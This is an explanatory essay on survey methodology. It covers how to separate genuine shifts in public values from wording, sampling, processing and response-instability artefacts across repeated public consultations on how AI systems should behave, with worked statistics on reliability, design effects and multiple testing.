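# Telling real value change from measurement artefacts in repeated public consultations on AI behaviour

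## Repeated public consultations on AI behaviour and what a shift between them can contain

In a public consultation on AI behaviour, an AI developer, a government or a civil-society group asks members of the public how AI systems should act, such as which requests a chatbot should refuse or how it should handle a political argument. Several organisations have run such consultations since 2023. Some plan to repeat them, and some revise the written rules for their AI systems in light of the answers. A round is one occasion on which a public answers. If the answers differ between two rounds, people's values may have changed, or the wording, the sample or the arithmetic may have changed while their values stayed the same, and both can produce the same percentages.

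### The exercises so far

The earliest of the main exercises, now mostly of historical interest, took place in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways of bringing public input into AI, asked a sample of Americans to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where participants vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. They then trained a language model to follow the statements with the broadest agreement.

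OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) mentions pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and draft rules. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, August 2025) reports a fuller exercise. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where opinions differ, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to draw up proposals for changing the Spec; it adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. The tasks in the pilots and the August survey differ too much for a comparison to show a trend. In *Inside our approach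 to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said that it was still investing in collective alignment and that public feedback and new capabilities were among its reasons for updating the Spec. As of October 2026, it does not appear to have published a second survey of this kind.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues come closest to a running series. According to its *Global Dialogues*, the organisation recruits people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and brings them together for 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for large-group discussion. Some questions are meant to recur in every round, and others come from partners such as AI companies and governments. The organisation's two accounts of 2025 conflict. *How the World Lives with AI* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries, while *Democracy and AI* counts six dialogues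 with over 10,000 participants. The organisation offers the results to policymakers and developers. Agnew, its research director, also describes treating them as the correct answers when testing how well language models predict the answers of particular social groups. For 2026, the organisation announced panels that would question the same people more than once.

The Anthropic Public Record has by far the largest sample. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from the online panel of the polling company YouGov between 1 November and 11 December 2025. It asked more about hopes, fears, trust and regulation than about chatbot behaviour, and it calls the results a baseline. This survey of the general public is separate from the AI-led interviews with Claude users in 159 countries that Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* presents. The company intends to repeat the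 Public Record regularly, "evolving in scope" as new topics come up. No second wave seems to have appeared by October 2026.

A second round has been published for a related kind of survey. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) lists the answers of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 beside those of 1,330 in February and March, question by question. However, it is a survey of attitudes towards AI, not a consultation on rules.

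### What would count as a change of values

The organisers tend not to distinguish between values, views and preferences. Huang and colleagues are more careful and call "value" and "preference" contested constructs, so any definitions have to be working ones. A value is what a person thinks matters or is right. A belief, as used here, is what a person thinks is the case. An attitude is a general leaning for or against something, such as trust in AI companies, and is usually based on both values and beliefs. A preference is a ranking of the available options, like the rankings that OpenAI's participants gave to four replies.

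In the Public Record, Anthropic asked two questions about each of 14 workplace tasks: how well an AI tool could do the task today, which is a belief, and how much AI involvement the respondent would want in it, which is a preference. The more capable people thought AI was at a kind of task, the more willing they were to have it involved. Preferences could therefore shift before the next round simply because AI had got better at the work, or because people had heard that it had.

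One question about AI companies asked what should happen to ensure that AI develops in humanity's interest, and some 44% of respondents put "prioritise safety over growth" among their top three answers. Although that answer sounds like a value, the question is largely about what works. Someone could drop safety from their top three next year because they had concluded that legal liability would achieve more, and still care about safety as much as before.

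Genuine value change is a lasting change in what people think matters or is right. "Genuine" means that the change is real, not that it is good. If the public came to care less about cruelty to animals, the change would be genuine, though most people would call it a loss. The definition also does not depend on the cause. If an advertising campaign persuades people to adopt a new conviction, they do hold it, although a developer might have good reasons for keeping it out of the AI's rules. "Lasting" excludes short-lived reactions to events such as a week of bad news.

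An artefact is a difference between rounds that comes from how the answers were collected or processed. Artefacts can create puzzles like one in the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues. *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 37% of people agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for nearly the same statement, with "local elected representatives" in place of government ones. A reader who took these for two rounds would see a 21-point shift. The change of wording might explain it, or the figures might have been mixed up, since *How the World Lives with AI* also gives 58% as the share who trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives.

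### The shift as a sum

Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer puts this statement to 1,000 people: "an AI assistant should refuse a legal request that most people find morally wrong". In the first round 54% agree. A year later the developer puts it to another 1,000 people and 60% agree. Nobody has run this survey, and the figures are made up. Write D for the observed shift, here six percentage points. Then

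D = V + B + R + M + C + P + e

where the terms have the following meanings.

| Term | What differs in the second round | How it might arise in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Values | More people think it wrong for a machine to assist in conduct that most people condemn |
| B | Factual beliefs | More people think that AI assistants can judge moral questions reliably |
| R | The referent: what respondents have in mind when they read "AI" | People used to picture a program that writes text, and now picture one that spends money and sends messages |
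| M | Measurement: wording, question order, the channel of the survey, willingness to say what one thinks | A new question about a shocking case comes just before this one |
| C | Who answers | The panel company supplies fewer people who use AI every day |
| P | Processing | Analysts drop the "don't know" answers before working out the percentage |
| e | Sampling error | By luck of the draw, the new thousand contains more supporters |

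M, C, P and e are artefacts. B and R fall between those and V because they involve a real change in what people think is true or what they are picturing, but people's values may have stayed the same.

The sum can be defined exactly by starting with the first round and changing its conditions, one at a time, to those of the second: people's values, then their beliefs, then the referent, and so on down the table. Each change moves the expected percentage by some amount, and these amounts add up to the expected difference between the rounds. The rest of the observed difference, e, is due to chance. The terms interact, however. If a new wording moves only respondents who already believe that AI systems are unreliable, the size of M depends on whether beliefs change before or after the wording. The total stays the same, but how much of it belongs to each term is partly a matter of convention.

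Each of these artefacts can be large even when its cause is ordinary. One such cause is a change in how percentages are calculated. In the Public Record, Anthropic keeps people who answer "don't know" in the base of its percentages. Suppose that in the invented example, 540 of 1,000 people agree in both rounds and 100 answer "don't know" in both. With everyone in the base, agreement is 54%. If a new analyst leaves out the undecided in the second round, agreement rises to 60% (540 out of 900), even though nobody has changed their answer.

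Data processing can also affect which principles make the final list. Huang and colleagues used a clustering algorithm, which sorted their voters into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the shares that agreed in each group. The cut-off for the final list was in effect 0.723. A statement with 88% support in both groups scores 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, and is included. Had the algorithm divided the same voters into three groups, each with 88% support, the statement would have scored about 0.68 and fallen below that cut-off. If the number of groups changed in this way when the exercise was repeated, the result could look like a fall in public support.

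The fear of losing jobs to AI is an example of C. Anthropic found this fear in 54% of people who use AI at work every day and 70% of those who do not use AI. The company weights its sample by state, age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, but not by AI use. If the next sample happened to contain ten percentage points more daily users and ten fewer non-users, while the population had not changed, the national figure would drop by 1.6 points (a tenth of the 16-point gap) even though nobody had become less afraid. If daily use had really spread through the population, the drop would not be an artefact, and the question would be whether using AI had changed people's minds about AI.

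An "evolving" questionnaire also contributes to M mechanically. Respondents to the Public Record chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. If an eighteenth hope were added and 20% of people chose it, the percentages for the other seventeen would fall by a total of 20 points, provided everyone still picked three.

### Why two rounds cannot separate the terms

One pair of rounds gives a single number, D, which is the sum of seven unknowns. A six-point shift fits V = 6 with everything else at zero. It also fits B = 4 and M = 2 with no value change, or V = −2, C = 2 and P = 6, in which case values moved in the opposite direction to the measured shift. A shift of zero is also ambiguous, since it might mean that nothing happened or that a wording effect of minus five points cancelled a value change of five.

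More respondents would help with only one of the seven, sampling error. The margin of error narrows as samples grow, and for the Public Record it is ±0.6 points nationally, so chance is very unlikely to produce a six-point shift between two surveys of that size. But a wording effect is as large with 52,000 respondents as with 1,000. Large samples may even make matters worse in practice, because they make small artefacts statistically significant.

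Adding more questions does not settle it either, at least not without further assumptions, because every question has its own V, B, R and M. Information that isolates one term does help. A developer can give the old wording to a random half of the second round's respondents and the new wording to the rest, and the gap between the halves estimates the effect of the wording. It can also ask separately what people believe about AI. Most such measures need planning before the second round goes out, but anyone with the raw answers from both rounds can later remove P altogether by processing them with the same procedure. Huang and colleagues, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project have all released data from their exercises, so a later analyst could at least start from the original answers.

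### The two ways of getting it wrong

Suppose the developer in the invented example takes the 60% at face value and makes its assistant refuse more legal requests. The assistant will then turn away some people with lawful purposes. If the six-point rise came from dropping undecided respondents, the public did not ask for this change, and a later analyst who includes them again will get 54% and may conclude that the public wants the rule reversed. If the rise came from new beliefs, it may well justify a new rule, but the developer should be ready to withdraw the rule if those beliefs turn out to be false, and it might do better to correct them in the first place.

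The opposite mistake is to put every shift down to noise. The assistant then keeps following a rule the public no longer supports, and it is hard to justify asking people to give their time to a consultation that can never change anything. This caution can also hide gradual change. If opinion moves by two points a year, someone who compares only neighbouring rounds may never see a convincing shift, even though the total after a decade is 20 points.

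How sure the developer needs to be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the change is genuine, F the harm from revising a rule needlessly and N the harm from neglecting a genuine change. Revising has an expected harm of (1 − p)F and leaving the rule alone has an expected harm of pN, so revising is better when p exceeds F/(F + N). If a needless revision does three times the harm of neglect, p has to exceed 75%. F and N are hard to quantify, but they plainly differ from rule to rule. OpenAI already behaves as if they do. It says it is less likely to adopt a change prompted by public input the higher the change would sit in the Model Spec's order of authority, whose higher levels contain the rules that users cannot override. The developer can also wait for another round, which does little harm in a series like the Global Dialogues, with a round every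 other month, but more when the next survey is a year or more away.

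## People who answer differently when nothing has changed

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even if only days have passed and they have learned nothing new. Because of this response instability, many answers can change in a second round of consultation without any change in values. Researchers measure it by asking the same people the same question again after a short time. The studies closest to AI consultations repeat questions about who should receive a kidney.

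### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Developers who want an AI system to follow people's moral views often ask each person, usually only once, to choose between pairs of options, then fit a model to the choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether asking once is enough. Participants chose which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. They made 60 such choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session with the details in a new order.

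The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second. On pairs where nearly everyone preferred the same patient, individuals repeated their own choice at least 99% of the time. On the pairs that divided people in the second study, they repeated it 86 to 88% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer to all six pairs every time. Careless clicking does not seem to explain the changed answers. Participants saw a window for confirming each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the divisive pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

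Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a larger version, reported in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence. They recruited 1,410 people and report on the 404 who completed at least three of five sessions and passed the attention checks. Consecutive sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. The researchers described each patient with eight details, including the years of life a transplant would add and time already spent on the waiting list. Six of the 60 pairs appeared twice in every session. In one of these pairs, given in the paper's extended version, patient A has no dependent children, does not drink, has no record of serious crime and is obese. Patient B has three dependent children, takes one drink a day, has two convictions for serious crimes and is of normal weight. The two are otherwise identical.

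A person's response stability on a repeated pair is the share of showings in which they gave their more frequent answer. Someone who picks patient A in eight showings out of ten scores 0.8. On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven details favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. The measure makes people look somewhat steadier than they are, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck. A person who tossed a coin at each of six showings would still score about 0.66 on average.

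Instability was higher on pairs that a person found difficult, among people who took more details into account, and when people took longer to decide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is not just random noise. But I would expect noise to produce the same pattern for difficulty, or at least the data do not rule this out.

They measure difficulty by fitting weights to a person's other choices, using those weights to score each patient, and checking how close the two scores are. When the scores are nearly equal, a small random disturbance can reverse the choice. In the standard model they use, a person whose score for patient A is 2 points higher than for the other patient chooses A 88% of the time, while a person with equal scores chooses A half the time. Someone with fixed values would therefore still sometimes change their answer on close calls.

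The researchers also looked for changes in how people decide. For each person and session they fitted a logistic model, a formula that predicts choices from weighted patient details, and had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between the two sets of predictions beyond what chance would give:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

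If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.70. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12).

Two such models can disagree even if the person applied the same rule throughout, because 60 choices are too few to estimate the weights precisely. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated decision-makers who always followed a strict order of priorities. Models of a simulated decision-maker's sessions agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for a real person's sessions. More than half of the disagreement would therefore arise even if people were perfectly consistent, and the rest could be random slips or real changes of rule. Keswani and colleagues do not report a similar benchmark. The slight decline they found over time is harder to attribute to poor fitting, which should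 be as bad after two days as after eight.

### Four groups and several possible reasons

To look for reasons, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each of the two measures, which produced four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Behaviour over the sessions | Suggested mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few details, and on fewer as time went on | Growing reliance on the most important detail |
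| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more details, then narrowed them down | Growing reliance on the most important detail |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many details throughout | Little change in preferences, but complicated decisions |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many details and kept changing their weights | Treating each pair as a separate case, or answering partly at random |

A median split puts about half the participants on the unstable side no matter how steady they all are, so the group sizes do not show how common unstable values are. The evidence for changing weights in the last group is also weaker than it looks, because the measure adds up squared changes from session to session. It can only grow, and random answers would make it grow too.

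The people who came to use fewer details may have been tired and taken a short cut, in which case a developer should prefer their earlier answers. The later answers are the better guide if they had instead worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that an individual's choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot settle this, because they contain no information about why the person changed. They recommend also asking people for their reasons. But such reports are flawed too. After the fifth session, participants in their study rated how much each detail had influenced them, and the ratings matched the choices least well among people with stable answers, who named more details than they seemed to use.

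Instability also makes people harder to predict. Small neural networks trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on everyone's choices together. The small networks also tended to get worse on later sessions for people who were unstable on both measures. Part of the gap is unavoidable, since even a model that had learned someone's values perfectly could not predict random departures from those values.

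### Do changed answers last?

Lasting changes would be better evidence of a change of mind than a single switch. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) looked for lasting changes using six dilemmas in which an action would kill one person and save five. They asked 288 people, most of them British, to rate each action on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and asked them again 6 to 8 days later. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the scale (8 to 20%, depending on the dilemma).

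About a week later, 241 of the participants answered a third time. People who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma had about five times the odds of crossing it again, which put them back on the side where they had started. One would expect this from people who hover near the middle, and it is hard to reconcile with reasoned changes of mind. Less than a fifth of the changes came from people who reported changing their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it. Dilemmas of this kind are unusual, but Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* found similar stability in answers to two general questionnaires about morality.

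### What random reversals do to totals

A consultation usually reports totals, and it may seem that random changes in both directions would cancel out. They do so only in part. Suppose that 70% of 1,000 people truly agree with a rule, and that each person has a 10% chance of giving the opposite of their true answer. Of the 700 supporters, 630 say that they agree, and 30 of the 300 opponents say so by mistake. The total is 660, or 66%. In general, if p is the true share and q the chance of a reversal, the observed share is

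a = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If the same people answer the question again, a person's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a reversal, which happens with probability 2q(1 − q), here 18%. About 90 people switch from agreement to disagreement and about 90 switch the other way. The share who agree stays at 66%, apart from chance variation, but about 180 people appear to have changed their minds although nobody has. A count of switchers is therefore poor evidence that the public is rethinking its values.

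Smith and Stephenson note in *An Analysis of Test/Retest Experiments*, their study of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, that random reversals pull a two-way split towards 50/50. If the reversal rate, q, is the same in both rounds, it creates no shift between them, but it multiplies any real shift by 1 − 2q. At a rate of 10%, a true rise of ten points would show up as eight. If the reversal rate changes, the total moves without any change in values. For example, if the second round's respondents are more hurried and q rises from 10 to 20%, observed agreement falls from 66 to 62% while true agreement stays at 70%.

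A developer can estimate q by asking a random part of each round's respondents the same question again a week or two later. If a share s of them switch and nobody's values have changed, then q = (1 − √(1 − 2s))/2, and the true share who agree is (a − q)/(1 − 2q). For example, if 18% switch and 66% agree, q is 10% and the true share is 70%. The gap should be long enough for people to forget their first answer, since those who remember it may repeat it. The correction also assumes that everyone is equally likely to slip, in either direction. The kidney studies suggest otherwise, so it gives a rough figure at best. If people tend to err in one direction, perhaps because agreeing feels more polite, their errors can move the total away from 50/50 as well as towards it.

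### Separating error from change with a third round

Researchers often summarise a retest by the correlation between people's first and second answers, which they call test-retest reliability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found an average of 0.66 between their first two rounds, a little below the 0.70 that psychologists conventionally regard as adequate. But random error and real change both lower this correlation, and researchers cannot tell them apart with only two rounds. The correlation is 0.60 in the example with 10% reversals, but it could also be 0.60 if people made fewer errors and some had really changed their views.

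The sociologist David Heise published a solution in 1969 that uses three rounds with the same people. Random error weakens the correlation between two rounds by the same factor however far apart they are, whereas real change builds up over time. Write r12 for the correlation between answers in rounds 1 and 2, and likewise r23 and r13. Let R be the reliability of the question, and let s12 and s23 be the correlations between people's true positions in neighbouring rounds. Then

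r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only the reliability:

R = r12 × r23 / r13

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 between the first and second rounds, 0.60 between the second and third, and 0.54 between the first and third (r13). Reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.54, or 0.67, so about a third of the variance in answers is temporary error. The correlation between people's true positions in the first and third rounds is 0.54 / 0.67, or 0.81. An r13 of 0.60 would have implied that all the instability was error, as in the example where nobody changed, while an r13 of 0.36 would have implied that it was all real change.

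The method assumes that reliability is the same in every round. A later version by Wiley and Wiley assumes instead that the amount of error is the same, and Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* illustrates both with data. Errors in different rounds must also be unrelated, so people who remember and repeat a mistaken answer will make the question look more reliable than it is. The method also assumes that a person's true position in the first round affects their true position in the third only through the second. People who drift away from an old conviction and later return to it violate this assumption.

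*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* reports that even small violations of the last assumption can badly distort the estimates, and that chance can distort them too, especially when true positions are unstable. In the worked example, an r13 of 0.50 would lower the estimated stability from 0.81 to 0.69, and an r13 of 0.58 would raise it to 0.93. With 1,000 respondents, sampling error alone could shift r13 by about that much.

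Heise's method relies on correlations, which depend on where people stand relative to one another. It can therefore show how much individuals have changed places, but not whether they have all moved together. If everyone became one point more cautious about AI on a seven-point scale, the correlations would stay the same and the method would indicate perfect stability. A developer also has to compare the averages to see whether the public as a whole has moved. The panels that the Collective Intelligence Project announced for 2026 could supply the data for this method if the same people answer at least three times, although taking part repeatedly may itself change their answers.

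### Is there a stable value behind an unstable answer?

Heise's method assumes that each person has a true position. Political scientists have argued about this since 1964, when Philip Converse examined the answers of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had changed sides on policy questions, yet their answers were about as consistent over four years as over two. If their views had been changing gradually, their answers should have been less consistent over the longer interval. Converse concluded that some people held firm views while many others had none and answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

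If Converse is right, a consultation's total combines real opinions with random answers. Suppose that 60% of respondents have a view on a rule, that four in five of them support it, and that the other 40% choose between support and opposition at random. Observed support is then 68%, with 48 points from people who have a view and 20 from random answers. If half of the random answerers then form views and split the same way as those who already had one, support rises to 74%, although nobody who already had a view has changed it. Organisers should therefore offer a "no opinion" option and ask whether people had thought about the issue before, so that they can tell new opinions from changed ones.

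Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the questions were at fault. He reanalysed the same interviews, allowing for measurement error, and found that the underlying attitudes were very stable. Education and interest in politics did little to explain the size of people's errors, which suggested that the errors came more from vague questions than from uninformed citizens. On this view, a consultation can recover real values by asking better questions and more of them. If a single question has a reliability of 0.67, the average of three equally reliable questions about the same value has a reliability of 0.86.

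The equal correlations that Converse found fit both accounts, since error spread over everyone can produce the same pattern as random answers from a few. Asking each person the same question many times is more informative. If people were either firm or random, their stability scores should cluster near 100% and somewhat above 50%. On one of the divisive pairs in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, 20 people were in the 80% and 90% bands, as many as in the 100% band. The people in the 80% and 90% bands had a leaning but did not always follow it. That counts against strictly dividing people into those with views and those without, at least for kidney choices.

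To explain such leanings, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that most people hold several considerations that pull in different directions, and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. Someone might think that an AI assistant should respect adults' choices and also that it should not help with cruelty. Asked about a legal but widely condemned request, this person may agree with a refusal on Monday and object to it on Thursday, and neither answer is a mistake. Zaller and Feldman found that people who mentioned considerations on both sides gave less stable answers. The near-perfect stability on easy kidney pairs fits their account too, although Achen could reply that an imprecise measure also works well when the difference is large.

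A consultation's totals can shift because the news has brought one consideration to mind, even though people still hold all the others. Organisers can ask people for the best reason on each side and check whether the reasons have changed or only their prominence. They can also collect answers over several weeks, so that a single event has less influence.

Some psychologists argue that people often construct a preference while answering rather than retrieve an existing one. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues ran six studies with 719 participants and found that the way of asking could reverse which of two actions people judged more moral. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) conducted 20 interviews about kidney allocation. Four people changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed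 uncertainty about their judgments.

If people construct their answers when asked, the procedure partly determines what the public appears to value. An hour of discussion and a two-minute questionnaire may then produce different preferences without either being a distorted version of the other. Organisers would have to decide which conditions make an answer authoritative, such as time to think and exposure to opposing arguments, and keep those conditions the same in every round. They could also ask again at the end of a session and treat the later answer as the considered one, provided people are not just tired by then.

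## Sampling error, the smallest detectable change and testing many questions

Sampling error (e) is the only term in the sum for an observed shift whose likely size can be calculated from a formula, at least for random samples.

### How large a shift has to be

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the result of asking everyone. If shares p1 and p2 come from two separate samples of n1 and n2 people, the standard error of the shift between them is

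SE = √( p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2 )

With 1,000 people in each round and support near 50%, the standard error of the change in support between rounds is 2.24 percentage points. If opinion had not moved, 95% of observed shifts would fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero, or 4.4 points. Researchers conventionally call larger shifts statistically significant.

In the invented example, agreement that an AI assistant should refuse widely condemned requests rose from 54% to 60%, a shift of 2.7 standard errors. If nothing had changed, the probability of a shift at least this large in either direction (the p-value) would be about 0.007.

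Two rounds of this size cannot reliably detect a true change of 4.4 points, however. Sampling error would push the observed shift below the threshold about half the time. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true shift that would pass the threshold with a stated probability, called the power of the design. For the usual 80% it is

minimum detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

The 0.84 is there because 80% of results fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. With 1,000 people per round, the smallest detectable change is 6.3 points.

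### The cost of weighting

These figures assume that every respondent counts equally, which is seldom so in practice. Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024), in *Institutions of Democracy National Panel*, describe the panel that the Annenberg Public Policy Center uses for its surveys. College graduates made up 52% of the people who answered the panel's first survey but 36% of the population it was meant to represent, so the researchers gave graduates less weight. Weighting of this kind corrects a known imbalance, but the result then depends more heavily on fewer people. The design effect is the factor by which this inflates the variance. Su and colleagues calculate it from each respondent's weight, w, with a formula by the statistician Leslie Kish:

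design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

If half the respondents have a weight of 0.3 and the other half 1.7, the design effect is about 1.5. A thousand respondents then give as much precision as 667 equally weighted ones, and the standard error grows by a factor of √1.5, or 22%. The significance threshold rises to 5.4 points and the minimum detectable change to 7.7. For the shift from 54% to 60%, the p-value rises from 0.007 to about 0.03.

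Organisations do not always publish a design effect, but a reader can infer it from the margin of error. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin is at most 98/√n percentage points. That would be 0.43 points for the 51,993 respondents to the Public Record, but Anthropic reports 0.6. The implied design effect is (0.6/0.43)², or about 1.9, though it could be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3 because the reported margin is rounded. Some of the design effect presumably comes from the sampling plan. Anthropic aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of population, so it has to weight Californians up and people in small states down.

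The design effect can also change between rounds. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a margin of error of ±1.6 points for 5,166 people in August 2026, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. For a survey of 9,750 members of the same panel in May and June, Pew gives ±1.4 points, which implies about 2.0.

For two separate rounds of equal size and margin, the significance threshold is 1.4 times the published margin of error, and the minimum detectable change is about twice the margin. AP-NORC (2026) gives a margin of 4.0 points for a poll of 1,133 adults, so two such polls could reliably detect only a change of about 8 points. Two rounds of the Public Record could detect a change of 1.2 points nationally, but only about 18 points in Wyoming, where Anthropic's margin is 9.1 points.

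### Asking the same people again

Re-interviewing the first round's respondents removes much of the sampling error, because a sample that happened to contain too many supporters the first time will contain about as many the second time. The standard error becomes

SE = √( SE1² + SE2² − 2r × SE1 × SE2 )

where SE1 and SE2 are the standard errors of the two rounds and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. With support near 50%, r is about 0.60 if each person has an 11% chance of reversing their true answer in each round. The standard error with 1,000 people then falls from 2.24 to 1.41 points. The minimum detectable change falls from 6.3 to 4.0 points. A developer would need 2,500 people in each round to achieve this with separate samples. Unstable answers lower r and so reduce the gain. If only some respondents return, the gain shrinks roughly in proportion. People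 who return may also differ from those who drop out, or answer differently because they have taken part before.

### Forty questions at once

If a developer repeats a 40-question consultation and tests each question for change at the 5% level, an average of two will show a statistically significant shift even if no opinions have changed. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

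The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of at least one false positive below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 questions, a p-value must be below 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The shift from 54% to 60% fails this test even without a design effect. The correction would be unnecessary if the developer had named this question in advance as the only one that would decide the rule. Bonferroni also makes real changes harder to detect, as these figures for 1,000 respondents per round show.

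| Design | Minimum detectable change, one question | With Bonferroni correction for 40 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples, equal weights | 6.3 points | 9.1 points |
| Separate samples, design effect 1.5 | 7.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Same people, r = 0.60, equal weights | 4.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Same people, r = 0.60, design effect 1.5 | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |

A developer who reviews dozens of rules may be willing to accept a few false alarms as long as most of the reported changes are real. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure for this in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the changes that a researcher reports. It works as follows for m questions and a tolerated rate q:

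1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each p-value its own threshold, q × k/m, where k is its place in the list.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is at or below its threshold.
4. Report that change and every change above it in the list.

Suppose that q is 5% and that the smallest p-values among the developer's 40 questions are the invented ones below. The shift from 54% to 60% ranks sixth, and all the later p-values exceed their thresholds.

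| Place | p-value | Threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 | Report | Report |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.00250 | Report | Report |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.00375 | Report | Do not report |
| 4 | 0.0041 | 0.00500 | Report | Do not report |
| 5 | 0.0064 | 0.00625 | Report | Do not report |
| 6 | 0.0067 | 0.00750 | Report | Do not report |
| 7 | 0.0210 | 0.00875 | Do not report | Do not report |

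The fifth change misses its own threshold, but the developer reports it because the sixth passes. The six-point shift therefore counts as a discovery partly because several other questions moved too. It would have failed if its p-value had ranked second. With a design effect of 1.5, its p-value of 0.027 would meet its own threshold only if at least 22 of the 40 questions had p-values that low. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation between them, but it may not hold for answers that compete, such as support for and opposition to the same rule.

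Surveys about AI can easily reach these numbers. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares answers from 1,232 Americans in 2021 with answers from a new sample of 1,169 in 2023. Both groups answered the same 86 questions, some of them demographic. Testing every question at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms on average if nothing had changed. The paper reports significant increases in moral concern for AI and in how far people attribute minds to it. Support for giving legal rights to sentient AI rose from 37.2% to 38%, well short of the roughly four-point change needed for significance even before allowing for weights.

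### Why the largest shifts look too large

Summaries of a second round tend to lead with the questions where responses shifted most, which are also those where sampling error is most likely to have exaggerated the shift. Suppose a consultation asks 40 independent questions, with 1,000 respondents per round and support near 50% on each question. If no opinions changed between rounds, the largest observed shift would have an even chance of exceeding 5.3 percentage points.

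Reporting only the significant changes also exaggerates the size of real ones. A true shift of 3 points would exceed the 4.4-point threshold about 27% of the time, and the estimates that exceeded it would average 5.7 points. Correcting for multiple tests increases this exaggeration because it raises the threshold.

The developer can measure the selected shifts again in a third round, or pull every estimate towards the average shift across all questions. If the average shift is zero and true shifts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best estimate is the observed shift multiplied by 3²/(3² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of the observed shift. With a standard error of 2.24 points, this factor is 0.64, so an observed rise of 6 points becomes an estimated rise of 3.9 points.

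### Two rounds of the Annenberg survey

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of attitudes with two rounds. Of the 1,320 people who answered in June and July, 1,241 had also answered in February or March. The center therefore calculated each shift twice, first as if the samples were separate, which overstates the error, and then using only the people who answered both rounds.

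| Answer | Spring | Summer | Shift, full samples (95% interval) | Shift, same people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) | +12.5 (9.0 to 16.1) |
| Support new data centres in their area | 21.3% | 14.4% | −6.9 (−10.8 to −3.1) | −7.1 (−10.1 to −4.0) |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to 7.1) |
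| Government has done too much to regulate AI | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to 2.9) | −0.6 (−3.1 to 1.9) |
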